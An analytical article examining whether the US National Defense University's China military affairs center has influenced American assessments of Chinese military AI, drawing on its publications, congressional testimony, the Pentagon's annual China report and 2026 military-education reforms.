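# The NDU Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs and US views of Chinese military AI

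## The center and what it has written about Chinese military AI

The Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs is a small research group at the US National Defense University (NDU), which educates senior officers and officials in Washington. It is part of the university's research arm, the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), and studies the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Congress created the center in 1999 to inform US policymakers about China's military. Chinese leaders have since made artificial intelligence (AI) a stated aim of military modernization, and US officers, legislators and Pentagon officials have had to judge what the PLA can do with it. The center is one of several possible sources of their views.

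Its official mandate makes influence plausible without demonstrating it. Much depends on how often the center has written about AI at all.

### Mandate and staff

Section 914 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000*, which became law on 5 October 1999, required the Secretary of Defense to establish the center by 1 March 2000 and appoint a director by 1 June 2000. Congress wanted the center fully operational a year later. The director had to be a distinguished scholar who had published on Chinese political, strategic and military affairs. The provision appears as a note to the *National Defense University* section of the U.S. Code.

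Congress directed the center to study China's national goals, strategic posture and ability to build an effective military, to inform policymakers in the Defense Department, Congress and the rest of the government, and to share its findings widely. The center's current mission statement, on the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs* page, describes the subject matter in almost the same words but doesn't mention policymakers, although the statute still requires the center to inform them. The mission statement calls the center a "national focal point and resource center" for research and exchanges, wording that also appears in National Defense University's *The Beginnings*, an older history of the university.

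Section 1202 of the same act created the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Congress required the Secretary to send it to four committees by 1 March each year, in classified and unclassified form, with forecasts reaching 20 years ahead. The report had to cover Chinese grand strategy, the situation in the Taiwan Strait, the size and location of Chinese forces, and changes in doctrine. It also had to cover Chinese efforts to obtain "information, communication, space and other advanced technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. In the act for fiscal year 2010, Congress changed the report's subject to "military and security developments", the phrase in the title of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2013). Erickson (2025), in *U.S. Department of Defense/War Annual Reports to Congress on China's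 Military Power*, counted 25 editions up to the one the Pentagon released in December 2025.

Congress created the center and the annual report in the same law and gave them overlapping subjects, but the text does not show that it designed them to work together. Section 914 gives the center no part in writing the report, and section 1202 does not require the Secretary to consult the center. Evidence that either influenced the other would have to come from the report's contents or from someone who worked on it.

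A year later, Congress also created the U.S.-China Security Review Commission, under a law of 30 October 2000. It is now called the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission). The American Institute in Taiwan (2002) described it as a bipartisan body of 12 members, required to monitor and report on the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China. It holds hearings and reports to Congress every year. Technology was on its agenda from the start. Byrd (2002), in *U.S.-China Security Review Commission Annual Report*, told the Senate that the Commission's first report portrayed a China determined to acquire "a vast array of high technology".

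The center's page names only four people: the director, Phillip Saunders; a senior research fellow, Joel Wuthnow; and two research fellows, Elliot Ji and Andrew Taffer. Interns and outside co-authors add to the output, but these four have to cover the whole Chinese military, so any one subject will get only a fraction of their time.

The center does not list AI among its main areas of focus, though AI could fit under several of them. One version of its page lists the People's Liberation Army (PLA), PLA warfighting and Chinese territorial disputes. Another lists "Chinese Industry and Innovation" instead of PLA warfighting.

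NDU's organization is another reason to expect little on AI from the China center. The center is one of four research centers in the Institute for National Strategic Studies, which was founded in 1984 and also includes a university press. Another of the four is the Center for Disruptive Technology and Future Warfare, whose stated job is to assess new technologies and what they mean for the conduct of war. A study of Chinese military AI could come from either center, so evidence that NDU has written about the subject doesn't show that the China center has.

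### The three stages of PLA modernization

Chinese military writers describe modernization in three stages. Mechanization means equipping the force with modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and artillery. Informatization means linking those forces through information technology and networks. Intelligentization means building AI and related technologies into weapons, command and operations. Barker (2021), in *Giving Precision Munitions 'Eyes' and a 'Brain'*, dates the PLA's doctrinal focus on informatization to the early 2000s and traces the idea to the US military's network-centric operations. Intelligentization became prominent in PLA writing in the second half of the 2010s, and Xi Jinping called on the military to accelerate it in his report to the 2017 Party Congress. China's July 2019 defense white paper, which Brookings (2020) quotes, said intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon" and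 warned of "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap.

The stages overlap. Barker quotes a Chinese author who calls intelligentization "the development and inheritance" of informatization. In practice, software that picks out a ship in an image is of little use to a commander without a sensor to supply the image and a network to carry the result. A study of PLA networks or command reform can therefore help a reader judge Chinese military AI even if it hardly mentions AI, which makes it harder to measure the center's contribution by counting titles.

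### Four steps for testing influence

The word "influence" can mean anything from a download to a changed war plan. It helps to separate four steps, each of which demands more evidence than the one before:

1. The work reaches an audience. An instructor assigns it, a legislator hears its author testify, or an analyst attends the briefing.
2. The audience cites it, in a footnote, a hearing record or a bibliography.
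3. The audience adopts its claims, so that a later document repeats a finding, a figure or an argument that a reader can trace to the center.
4. The work makes a difference that other sources would not have made. Without it, the audience would have believed something else, or come to the same belief later.

Most of the evidence about research institutes concerns reach and citation, because these leave records. If a Pentagon document cites a center study for the structure of a PLA command, the study influenced the document's account of PLA organization, but the citation is not evidence of influence on US views of Chinese military AI. A missing citation is only weak evidence that a study had no influence, since officials can use a study without citing it, particularly in classified work.

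Adoption is harder to establish because US analysts draw on the same Chinese texts. Barker's article quotes Xi's 2017 report to the Party Congress, and the Brookings paper quotes the 2019 white paper. Both conclude that China takes military AI seriously, and either could have reached that conclusion without the other. When the center and a Pentagon report agree on something that Xi said in public, the most likely explanation is that both drew on his statement. Convincing evidence of adoption would be more distinctive, such as a number that only the center had calculated or an interpretation that other analysts disputed at the time.

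The last step requires comparing the center's work with what other institutes had published by then. It is the hardest step, and it matters most to anyone who wants to know whether the center changed US thinking about Chinese military AI or merely shared in it.

### Counting the publications

As of 21 August 2025, the center's publication list appears to include only one item whose title concerns AI, Barker's article on target recognition. The National Defense University repository of works on the Chinese military has 35 entries dated from 2007 to 2025, and one of them, "The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation" (2022) by Amy Nelson and Gerald Epstein, has AI in its title. Neither author is among the center's four named researchers, and the center does not list the piece among its publications.

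The two collections differ, and neither is an accurate measure of the center's work. The repository covers the whole university, includes two issues of a journal from another NDU center, and omits Barker's article. Three of its 35 entries are recorded conversations, so at most 32 are research publications. Although the two lists are inaccurate in different ways, each contains one relevant title.

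Three of the other entries in the repository have Taiwan in the title, three concern nuclear weapons or the submarines that carry them, and three deal with relations between the party leadership and the army, two of them with titles about Xi Jinping's distrust of his own military. Several more cover operations far from China's coast. The center has also published on technology, and *Buy, Build, or Steal* (2011), by Saunders and Joshua Wiseman, examines how China acquires advanced military aviation technology. Neither list contains a comparable study of how the PLA acquires AI, though one would have fit well with the center's usual work.

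NDU's interest in how Chinese officers imagine future war predates the center. A 2009 list of Institute for National Strategic Studies publications includes Michael Pillsbury's *Chinese Views of the Future of Warfare*, dated September 1998, a year before Congress passed section 914. The center inherited the subject, but its books have mostly covered organization, operations and Taiwan rather than intelligentization.

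### Barker's study of target recognition

Barker was a research intern at the center when he wrote the article. It appeared in *China Brief*, a Jamestown Foundation publication, with the usual notice that the views were the author's own. Barker thanks four people, including Saunders, for their engagement and help. It is fair to call the article work from the center, though an intern's article in an outside periodical carries less institutional weight than a monograph from the university's press.

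Barker searched a large Chinese database of academic publications for work on "military target recognition", meaning software that finds and identifies military objects in images. He chose 16 papers, by number of citations where he could. By his rough count, papers applying deep learning to the subject increased by an average of 20 percent from 2016 to 2019. Many of the authors said openly that they wanted to develop precision-guided munitions that could recognize their own targets or, in the phrase that gave the article its title, to "install 'eyes' and a 'brain' in weapons".

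The software in these papers detects objects in an image, draws boxes around them, and classifies each one as a tank, a fighter or something else. The Chinese researchers relied heavily on two open-source programs for detection, SSD300 and YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which were written for civilian use and are fast enough to handle live video. They had to assemble their own military training images for classification.

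In the tests, the detection programs found military objects more than 80 percent of the time, but they did worse on small or closely packed targets. One group trained a network on satellite and aerial pictures to tell US military aircraft from civilian ones parked beside them, and reached roughly 92 percent accuracy. A 2020 dissertation also ranked objects by threat, using their type, distance, mobility and capacity to attack, with average accuracy in the low 90s.

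Each author ran their own test on their own images, so these figures cannot be compared with one another, and they are weak evidence of performance in combat. An error rate of 8 percent means about eight mistakes on an airfield with a hundred parked aircraft. Imagery analysts can tolerate that because a person checks the output, but no one checks the target a missile chooses for itself. Barker likewise judged the results good enough to help analysts but saw significant obstacles before the PLA could use AI to guide munitions.

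The obstacles he found in the papers were concrete:

- Graphics processors, the chips that such work needs, were expensive.
- The main algorithms came from abroad. Barker traced YOLO to a graduate student at the University of Washington and noted that the US Office of Naval Research had paid for part of its development.
- Realistic pictures of military equipment were scarce. One student reported that an internal military image database had too few targets of too few types, and had to collect and label more from open sources by hand.

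Barker mistakenly described deep learning as a form of "unsupervised" learning, in which a program trains itself without labeled examples, and treated the work of labeling as a problem for other methods. Detectors such as YOLO are deep networks, and their developers normally train them on labeled images, as the student's experience shows. The shortage of labeled military pictures therefore constrained the methods that the PLA's researchers favored, and was a somewhat more serious problem than the article suggests.

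His policy advice was more specific than most writing on the subject. He opposed restricting open-source software and proposed that the US military exploit its knowledge of which algorithms the PLA was using by looking for their weaknesses, poisoning their training data, and practicing against them in exercises. He did favor export limits on imagery, arguing that commercial satellite and drone pictures could fill the gap in Chinese training sets. Such distinctive recommendations would be useful for tracing adoption because a reader could recognize them in a later document.

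Papers of this kind are good evidence of what Chinese researchers are attempting and where they are stuck, since a student complaining about a poor dataset has little reason to mislead foreign readers. They are weaker evidence of what the PLA has bought or what its commanders would do. Of the nine Chinese research papers in Barker's notes, four are master's dissertations from universities outside the PLA, and the armed forces presumably do not publish their best results. Barker went further than this material allows when he concluded that the PLA was "failing forward", pushing AI into use whether or not it was mature, and that Americans should not expect US legal and ethical limits to guide Chinese development. He may be right, but 16 technical papers are not enough to establish a claim about command decisions.

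The article also describes the technology as it was in 2021. It covers image-recognition software from before large language models came into wide use, so an officer who relied on it now to understand Chinese military AI would be badly out of date.

### AI inside wider subjects

A count of titles shows what the center emphasizes, but it misses a chapter or a few pages on AI in a book about something else. Such passages are most likely to be in the center's studies of PLA organization and strategy. *China's Strategic Support Force* (2018), by John Costello and Joe McReynolds, is about the organization that the PLA set up at the end of 2015 to combine its space, cyber and electronic warfare units. The only AI title in the NDU repository is about the same force, which suggests that the two subjects are closely related. The PLA dissolved the force in April 2024 and gave its networks to a new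 Information Support Force. Wuthnow discussed the restructuring in a recorded conversation that year. He has also written about the PLA's Academy of Military Science, about its strategy textbook and, with the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, about Chinese military strategy.

Work of this kind could indirectly shape a reader's view of Chinese AI. Someone who knows which PLA body runs the networks, and how far the party leadership trusts its commanders, can better judge whether the PLA could hand decisions to software. This influence would be hard to prove, because an official who learned about PLA command from Wuthnow and then formed a sensible opinion about Chinese military AI would leave no trace connecting the two.

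The center's latest large work, Saunders and Wuthnow's *China's Quest for Military Supremacy* (2025), is also a general account of the PLA. The summary on the center's page, which seems to have been placed under the title of a different book, covers China's military ambitions and constraints and what it would take for the PLA to become a dominant global force. AI does not appear in the summary.

AI did not become more prominent in the center's work in the months after the book, either. The center's page lists five items from August and September 2025: an article on the risk of accidental war over Taiwan, a study of Chinese military diplomacy in Africa, a podcast, a newspaper quotation and a video on deterrence. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' China publications from September to November 2025 also include a report on Chinese thinking about countering US intervention and a piece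 on China's legal claims about "near space". None of these items has AI in its title.

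## How the center's work reaches officers

The center reaches officers most directly through professional military education, the schooling they receive at staff and war colleges during their careers, because it is part of a university that provides this schooling. A center that publishes little on AI could still shape officers' views of Chinese military AI if its researchers taught the subject or instructors assigned its books.

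### Teaching and reading lists

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *About Us* page lists research "in support of NDU academics" first in the institute's mission, ahead of support for the Secretary of Defense and the military commands. According to the page, the institute's research faculty teach and advise NDU students. The center's researchers presumably do some of this work, but the page doesn't list any courses or give the number of students, so it is unclear how many officers they reach or whether AI comes up.

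According to the same page, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, made the institute's center for studying weapons of mass destruction the focal point for education on that subject across the joint military schools. The page lists no such formal teaching role for the China center. Its researchers can offer expertise to the colleges, but the page mentions no requirement that the colleges use it.

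A syllabus would be better evidence because it would show which chapters an instructor chose to assign, and those chapters would show whether the subject was AI. No public course catalog, syllabus or reading list from NDU or the service war colleges appears to assign the center's books. Colleges don't have to publish what they assign, so instructors may well use the books anyway.

A small piece of evidence comes from lower in the ranks. For an hour-long online session, apparently in May 2020, a unit's intelligence staff listed the Pentagon's annual report for 2019 and two books from conferences that NDU had helped organize. Neither book has AI in its title, and one examines how the PLA prepares for domestic, border and maritime contingencies.

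The center's work may reach officers more through people than through reading lists. Christopher Sharman, who wrote a study for the center in 2015, now directs the China Maritime Studies Institute at the Naval War College. He organized the college's conference on the strengths and weaknesses of Chinese naval personnel, which DVIDS, the US military's media service, covered in *Naval War College Gathers China Experts to Discuss Personnel Strengths, Weaknesses*. AI came up there as a research tool, when Benjamin Rosen of the MITRE Corporation presented research on Chinese maritime issues that used large language models. Sharman's career connects the center to a war college, but it is weak evidence of what he teaches, because he has had other work and other colleagues in the decade since the study.

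### The conferences

The center also runs a yearly conference on the PLA with RAND, a US research organization, and Taiwan's Council of Advanced Policy Studies (CAPS). NDU Press has turned many of the papers into books, whose themes roughly show what the organizers thought important. *The Chinese Navy* (2011) and *The Chinese Air Force* (2012) each dealt with a single service. A 2015 book covered contingency planning, and *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA* (2019) covered the reorganization that began at the end of 2015. *The PLA Beyond Borders* (2021) dealt with overseas operations, and *Crossing the Strait* (2022) with a possible war over Taiwan.

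The 2018 meeting came closest to the subject of AI. Its theme was innovation and emulation, or what the PLA invents and what it copies from other armed forces. AI involves both. For example, Barker describes Chinese researchers adapting an American detection program. It is unclear whether any paper on AI from the meeting became a book chapter.

The center's researchers also speak at other military schools. On 25 and 26 March 2026, Saunders, Wuthnow and Ji took part in the Army War College's annual PLA conference at Carlisle Barracks, Pennsylvania. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *INSS Participates in 2026 Carlisle Conference on the PLA* (2026), the conference drew more than 100 military personnel, policymakers and China specialists, including people from the intelligence agencies. Saunders led a discussion of the purges of senior PLA leaders. Wuthnow and Ji presented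 papers, but the institute's account does not give their topics.

The Strategic Studies Institute's *Carlisle PLA Conference* page lists the theme as the PLA's capability to react to crises. The 2024 conference was about protracted war against China. AI could come up at either conference, but the organizers didn't choose either theme because of it. Carlisle is good evidence that people who work on China for the US government listen to the center's researchers, but the only subject on record for them there is party control of the army.

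### Takagi's study in *Joint Force Quarterly*

NDU's most substantial recent treatment of Chinese military AI came from outside the center. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) appeared in January 2025 in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal from NDU Press. Koichiro Takagi is a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force and was then head of a defense policy section on the Japan Joint Staff. His article is an example of the work that the university can put in front of officers.

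Takagi wanted to know whether Chinese military thinkers overlook the weaknesses of AI, as some US experts had suggested, or know about them and bet on the technology anyway. He examined every article on military theory that *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, published in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132 referred to intelligentization, more than a third. He found four main uses:

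| Expected use of AI | Articles | What the Chinese writers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | Predicting how a battle will develop, testing a commander's options and drafting plans |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Robots, deep-sea craft and groups of cheap weapons that coordinate like a flock of birds |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | Profiling a population and tailoring disinformation to change its opinions and behavior |
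| Situational awareness | 10 | Sorting the flood of data from satellites, radars and the internet |

Other articles dealt with training, logistics and weapons development.

Some of the writers on decision-making expected AI to take it over in three phases. At first a commander would ask a language model about similar past wars. Later the model would turn the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the last phase AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat. One argument was that AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates on the US bar exam, so it might surpass most commanders too. This argument is weak because exam questions have settled answers and no enemy is trying to mislead the candidate. Other writers in the same newspaper thought that AI could only assist human planners, or that only quantum computers could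 supply the computing power needed to keep up with a battle.

The newspaper's writers warned that unmanned weapons could escape control, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that operations could move faster than political leaders could respond, escalating a crisis nobody meant to start. They also noted that machine learning needs large amounts of labeled data, while reconnaissance and intercepted communications arrive unlabeled and the enemy plants false information among them. Two years earlier, Barker had found technical papers reporting the same shortage of labeled data. The problem is more likely to be real because engineers and a newspaper for officers both described it.

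Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's limits and knows that its reforms may rest on an overestimate of AI. He thinks it continues with them because its theorists expect AI to create new forms of war and want to design those forms instead of responding to an opponent's. He compares this hope with two ideas from the 1920s. Theorists wrongly expected bombing alone to win wars, but Germany developed its ideas for armored warfare while tanks were still crude and used them to defeat France in 1940. He advises the United States and its allies to develop their own military theory for AI and to follow the Chinese debate closely.

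His evidence supports the first half of the conclusion better than the second. Warnings in an official newspaper show that Chinese officers can discuss the risks openly, which refutes the idea that they have overlooked those risks. Takagi counts the articles on each use but says only that "many" or "some" discuss the dangers, so readers cannot tell how common the doubts are. Like Barker's technical papers, newspaper essays are weak evidence of what the PLA buys or how its commanders would act. The essays date from the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and their estimates of what language models can do are now far too low.

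Takagi also writes, mistakenly, that the 2017 Party Congress did not mention intelligentization. Xi's report to that congress called on the military to accelerate it. The error does little to weaken Takagi's argument, which concerns 2023, and it could help a researcher trace his influence. A war college paper that gave 2022 as the concept's first appearance at a congress, or repeated the figure of 132 articles, would probably have drawn on Takagi. That influence would still be credited to a Japanese officer and NDU Press rather than the center.

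### The 2026 changes to military education

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, changed where senior officers study. In a memorandum of 6 February, *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education*, Secretary Pete Hegseth ended graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard for active-duty personnel, starting in the 2026–27 academic year. He also ordered a review comparing programs at other leading universities with those at public universities and the military's own master's programs.

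Three weeks later he cancelled 93 fellowships that let senior officers spend a year at one of 22 outside institutions instead of a war college. The list in the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) includes 21 places at Harvard, seven at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and six at Georgetown University. Seven think tanks lost 15 places between them: four at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, two each at Brookings, the Atlantic Council, New America, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and one at the Stimson Center. RAND and CNA, another research organization that studies the PLA, are not on the list. Parnell (2026), in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*, confirmed that officers already enrolled could finish their studies.

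The memorandum also names 21 potential new partners: 15 civilian universities, three senior military colleges and three government programs. The list includes no think tanks, and NDU is not on it. One criterion for selection was "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department".

Hegseth then ordered a task force to examine the department's own schools. In the order, the Department of War's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges* (2026), dated 12 March, he warned against "the same biases, toxic ideologies, and intellectual conformity" that he saw in civilian schools. The Department of War's *Task Force to Ensure Senior Service Colleges Focus on Building Warfighters* describes a 90-day review and names NDU and its National War College.

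A broader order followed on 9 November, with 33 directives by Fletcher's count in *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (2026). Parry reported in *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (2026) that the colleges must introduce standardized wargames or comprehensive exams at the end of courses, and that the Pentagon wants most full-time faculty at senior colleges to have direct military or defense experience. AI instruction is due to expand from the 2027–28 academic year. New civilian faculty will get renewable three-year contracts instead of tenure. Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026), a summary of the department's release, adds that the colleges will judge them on teaching and "national security research".

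The effect on the center is a matter of inference. Officers who would have gone to CNAS or Georgetown may now attend a military college, where they are somewhat more likely to meet the center's researchers or read its books. The effect would be small, since only 93 places are involved and the department is looking for replacement universities. More teaching on AI could also create demand for readings on Chinese military AI. The center now has little to offer beyond Barker's 2021 article, and an instructor would probably find Takagi's article more useful.

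If NDU applies the three-year contracts to the institute's research faculty, newly hired researchers will have a reason to publish, but little time to learn one area of the PLA from Chinese sources and write a book about it. Shorter pieces on topical subjects such as AI would be the safer choice. The orders may not last, because Hegseth faces an impeachment effort in the House of Representatives.

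The surviving records for all these routes show only exposure, the first of the four steps for testing influence. They cover who spoke, what NDU printed and how many people attended. To show that the center changed officers' beliefs about Chinese military AI, a researcher would need officers' answers to the same questions before and after they encountered its work, along with answers from a similar group who never did. The new exams and wargames, the first of which are due in the 2027–28 academic year, could provide some of this evidence if they included questions about the PLA's use of AI and the colleges released the results.

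## Testimony to Congress and the Pentagon's annual report

Congress keeps a better record of whom it hears from than the military colleges do. Before a hearing, the Commission sends each witness a list of questions. The witness answers them in a written statement, speaks for about seven minutes and then takes questions from the commissioners. The Commission publishes the transcript and the statements, with footnotes, and uses the hearings to write its annual report and recommend action to Congress. Readers can therefore check what the center's researchers told the Commission about AI and whose work they relied on.

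The center lists eleven statements of testimony, dated from 2007 to 2023. They cover subjects such as nuclear forces, space, China's overseas activity and decision-making in Beijing, and none has AI in its title. Other parts of NDU also supply witnesses, so a count of NDU witnesses would overstate the center's role. For example, the program for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Military Power Projection and U.S. National Interests* (2020) lists one witness from the university's Africa Center and one from its National War College.

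### What the center's witnesses said about AI

For a June 2019 hearing on China's plan to build a "world-class" military, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Saunders about the Chinese defense budget. His written statement covers only that subject and does not mention AI. The transcript, *Hearing on a 'World-Class' Military* (2019), shows that AI came up when Admiral Michael McDevitt, a commissioner, asked how Americans should understand the phrase "world-class". Saunders replied that much of what the PLA was doing was catching up with Russia and the United States, but that it had begun to innovate in some fields. He named hypersonic weapons and AI as fields where it was "getting to the technology frontier", and said the Commission had done "great work in illuminating" them.

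The remark added little to what the commissioners already knew. Elsa Kania of CNAS had submitted a statement to them on Chinese military innovation in AI on 7 June, 13 days earlier. Saunders may have been referring to that statement or to older Commission work. In either case, he credited the Commission with the knowledge and offered no evidence of his own.

Saunders was more original about what could limit the PLA's use of AI. He wondered whether the PLA was neglecting unmanned systems in favor of aircraft carriers and stealth fighters because "pilots run their air force and ship drivers run their navy". He said that it had tried to recruit technically skilled students from China's best universities but had recently ended the program, partly because its officers didn't find the students military enough. He also questioned whether a top-down Leninist army could give its troops the initiative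 that helps them make good use of information technology. An army that can't keep technical people will have trouble adopting AI, however good the country's laboratories are. But Saunders was talking about the force as a whole and didn't apply these points to AI himself.

Wuthnow addressed the subject more directly in September 2020, when the Commission asked him about weaknesses in the PLA's personnel, doctrine and defense industry. *Projecting Strength in a Time of Uncertainty* (Wuthnow 2020), his 25-page statement, included one paragraph on intelligentization. He wrote that PLA "futurists" had explored the idea that AI and quantum computing would change the character of war and give China an edge if it excelled in them. He doubted that the doctrine behind PLA planning and training had kept pace, because the PLA had not revised its doctrinal regulations for more than a decade and its recent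 textbooks contained few references to the new technologies. Rising commanders might therefore not be learning how to use them.

Most of what Wuthnow told the commissioners on this subject came from another institute, CNAS. He cited a report that Kania wrote there in 2017 for intelligentization, and an article of hers for the age of the regulations. The commissioners had already heard from Kania herself.

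He offered two pieces of evidence of his own. He noted that the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, refers to AI only once. He also cited conversations with the academy's staff in late 2018 that suggested its technologists and military theorists still worked together very little, although the PLA had reorganized the academy to bring them closer.

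The textbook is weak evidence because it was seven years old and came out before intelligentization became prominent in PLA writing. There was a newer one to check, since M. Taylor Fravel had told the 2019 hearing that the PLA's own National Defense University revised its version of the book in 2017. The conversations are better evidence because few Americans could have had them and they concerned how the academy worked. If a later government document repeated the point about technologists and theorists, the center would be a plausible source.

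In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2020* (2020), the commissioners showed less interest in AI than in other subjects, asking Wuthnow about the South China Sea, purges in the PLA, Taiwan and access to Chinese publications. Two written questions after the hearing were about China's disputes with its neighbors. Commissioner Roy Kamphausen pressed him on whether the PLA's weaknesses affected its behavior. Wuthnow answered that they had little bearing on coercion short of war, which mainly requires large numbers of ships, but would show in a major war over Taiwan. By that reasoning, a failure to teach commanders about AI would also matter mainly in a major war.

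Wuthnow testified again in January 2022, on China's national security institutions, at a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The hearing's program, *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress* (2022), included a two-hour panel on foreign policy and national security decision-making. The Commission organized the hearing around the coming Party Congress, but research on such decision-making can also help show who in Beijing would authorize the use of an AI weapon.

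The Commission's questions partly explain the silence on AI. Wuthnow organized his 2020 statement around the questions it had sent him, and none of them mentions AI. The center's researchers may have known more about AI than they were asked to share. Still, the Commission picks witnesses for what it believes they know, and it did not seek the center's expertise on AI.

### The witnesses on military AI

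Three statements from CNAS and RAND dealt directly with Chinese military AI. Kania's, in 2019, was the first. RAND's 23-page *Testimony presented before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* covered generative AI and Chinese influence operations. Jacob Stokes of CNAS testified in February 2024 on the PLA's use of AI as a whole.

Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, explained why the PLA wants AI. Its planners believe that the networks connecting US forces are also a weakness. They hope to cut the satellite links, communications and supply systems that let those forces fight together, rather than sink ships one at a time. Finding these weak points during a battle requires processing more information than people can handle in time, so they want AI to do it.

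He was cautious about the PLA's progress. There was little public information on the AI systems it had in service, and none of its lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. However, Chinese companies could fly large groups of coordinated drones, and he expected the military to acquire that ability quickly. An April 2023 news report described a test of AI for aiming artillery. These judgments are almost three years old, and the field changes quickly.

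Stokes expected AI to enter Chinese command in three steps. The PLA would first use it in cyber operations to disrupt an enemy's communications, then to control its own drones and help plan battles, and finally in strategic decisions. China's leaders would hesitate to take the last step because the technology was immature and they insist on tight political control, above all over nuclear weapons. He also warned that a shortage of skilled people and a divided military bureaucracy could hold the PLA back.

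The center had covered several of these points. Five years earlier, Saunders had told the Commission about the PLA's recruiting trouble. Wuthnow had listed the PLA's personnel problems in 2020, and the center regularly studies party control of the army. Yet Stokes does not cite the center in any of the 17 notes to his sections on China's plans for AI and what the PLA had done with it. He cites Kania's testimony, CNA, RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a US Air Force institute that studies Chinese aerospace, speeches by Xi, and the Pentagon's annual reports for 2022 and 2023. He is only one witness, but he was writing for Congress on exactly this subject and could describe China's military AI without drawing on the center's work.

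### What the Commission did with the testimony

The center's testimony on other subjects did contribute to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's published work. *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority*, a section of the Commission's 2022 annual report to Congress, draws on a January 2022 hearing where Wuthnow, a researcher at the center, was one of several witnesses.

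No comparable path is visible for AI. When the Commission's staff wrote about the PLA's "world-class" ambitions in the 2019 annual report, they had almost nothing on AI from the center to quote. Saunders had given one unsourced sentence, while Kania had given a full statement. If that chapter cites Saunders, it would most likely be for defense spending, which he had researched.

Even where a recommendation follows testimony, the witness may not have caused it. At the June 2019 hearing, Fravel urged Congress to pay for more open-source research on China, and Saunders said he totally agreed. The Commission's annual report that November recommended restoring Open Source Enterprise, a government service that had collected and translated foreign publications. But the Commission's chairman, Carolyn Bartholomew, had told Fravel in reply that it had already recommended such investment in earlier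 years. Congress had still not acted when Wuthnow raised the matter again in 2020.

Wuthnow also asked the Commission to fund a new study of the PLA's weaknesses, to update the 2015 study it had paid RAND to write. He suggested including vulnerabilities created by the PLA's growing dependence on networked command and on satellites. Such a study could have covered AI, though he didn't propose it as a topic. His statement cites the 2015 study twice for its findings on PLA weaknesses.

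Saunders promoted the center's books more directly. He brought copies of *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA* to the 2019 hearing for the commissioners and other attendees, and he referred to its chapters so often that people laughed. The book reached its audience, but it is about the reorganization of the PLA rather than military AI.

### The Pentagon's wording on AI

The Office of the Secretary of Defense publishes the annual report on Chinese military power. The report can draw on classified intelligence, Defense Intelligence Agency work, and the same Chinese speeches and journals that outside researchers read. It includes few notes on its sources, so a reader who wants to trace a sentence about AI has to look for the same idea elsewhere and work out who had it first.

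The report's language on AI usually comes from an obvious Chinese source. In late 2020, after Wuthnow testified, the party's Central Committee set a goal of developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, with 2027 as the target date. Stokes traces the wording to the committee's communiqué, which is available in English. A Pentagon writer could describe the 2027 goal from that text alone. Wuthnow had described intelligentization as an idea that futurists were exploring, and the new goal made that description look dated within months.

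In its 2022 report, the Pentagon described "multidomain precision warfare", the PLA's name for its plan to find and attack weak points in US networks. Stokes had read widely in open sources but cites the Pentagon for the name, which suggests that the Pentagon was ahead of many outside analysts on this subject and was supplying them with material. The center's 2020 testimony could not have been the source, because Wuthnow does not mention such a concept in his passage on AI. He was asking whether the PLA had any up-to-date doctrine for the new technologies.

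The 2023 edition lists what the PLA hopes to gain from more autonomous drones in the air, on the sea and under it. The drones would work alongside crewed vehicles, attack in swarms, improve supply and distribute surveillance. Xi had called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" in a public speech in October 2022. The Pentagon's list is more detailed than that phrase, so the Pentagon evidently had other sources, but nothing in the list is distinctive of the center. The passage includes nothing like Barker's unusual proposals, such as poisoning the PLA's training data.

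Similar wording would prove little even if there were more of it, because American analysts paraphrase the same Chinese texts. A shared number would be better evidence, but a witness may have taken the number from the Pentagon. In his 2019 statement, Saunders estimated that China spent $30 billion to $50 billion a year more on defense than it admitted. The low end matches the gap in the Pentagon's 2018 report, which put 2017 spending at over $190 billion against an official figure of about $160 billion. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a similar gap. Saunders raised the top of his range after comparing these estimates with higher ones from two European institutes. If a later Pentagon report had put the gap at $30 billion, a reader might have credited Saunders with a figure he got from the Pentagon.

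In his 2020 statement, Wuthnow complained that the annual report's discussion of relations between the two militaries was typically "stock language" that had hardly changed in a decade, followed by a rote list of meetings. He asked Congress to order a fresh review. The center presumably had little say over those pages, or it would have improved them. His complaint doesn't cover the passages on technology, whose authors may have consulted different people.

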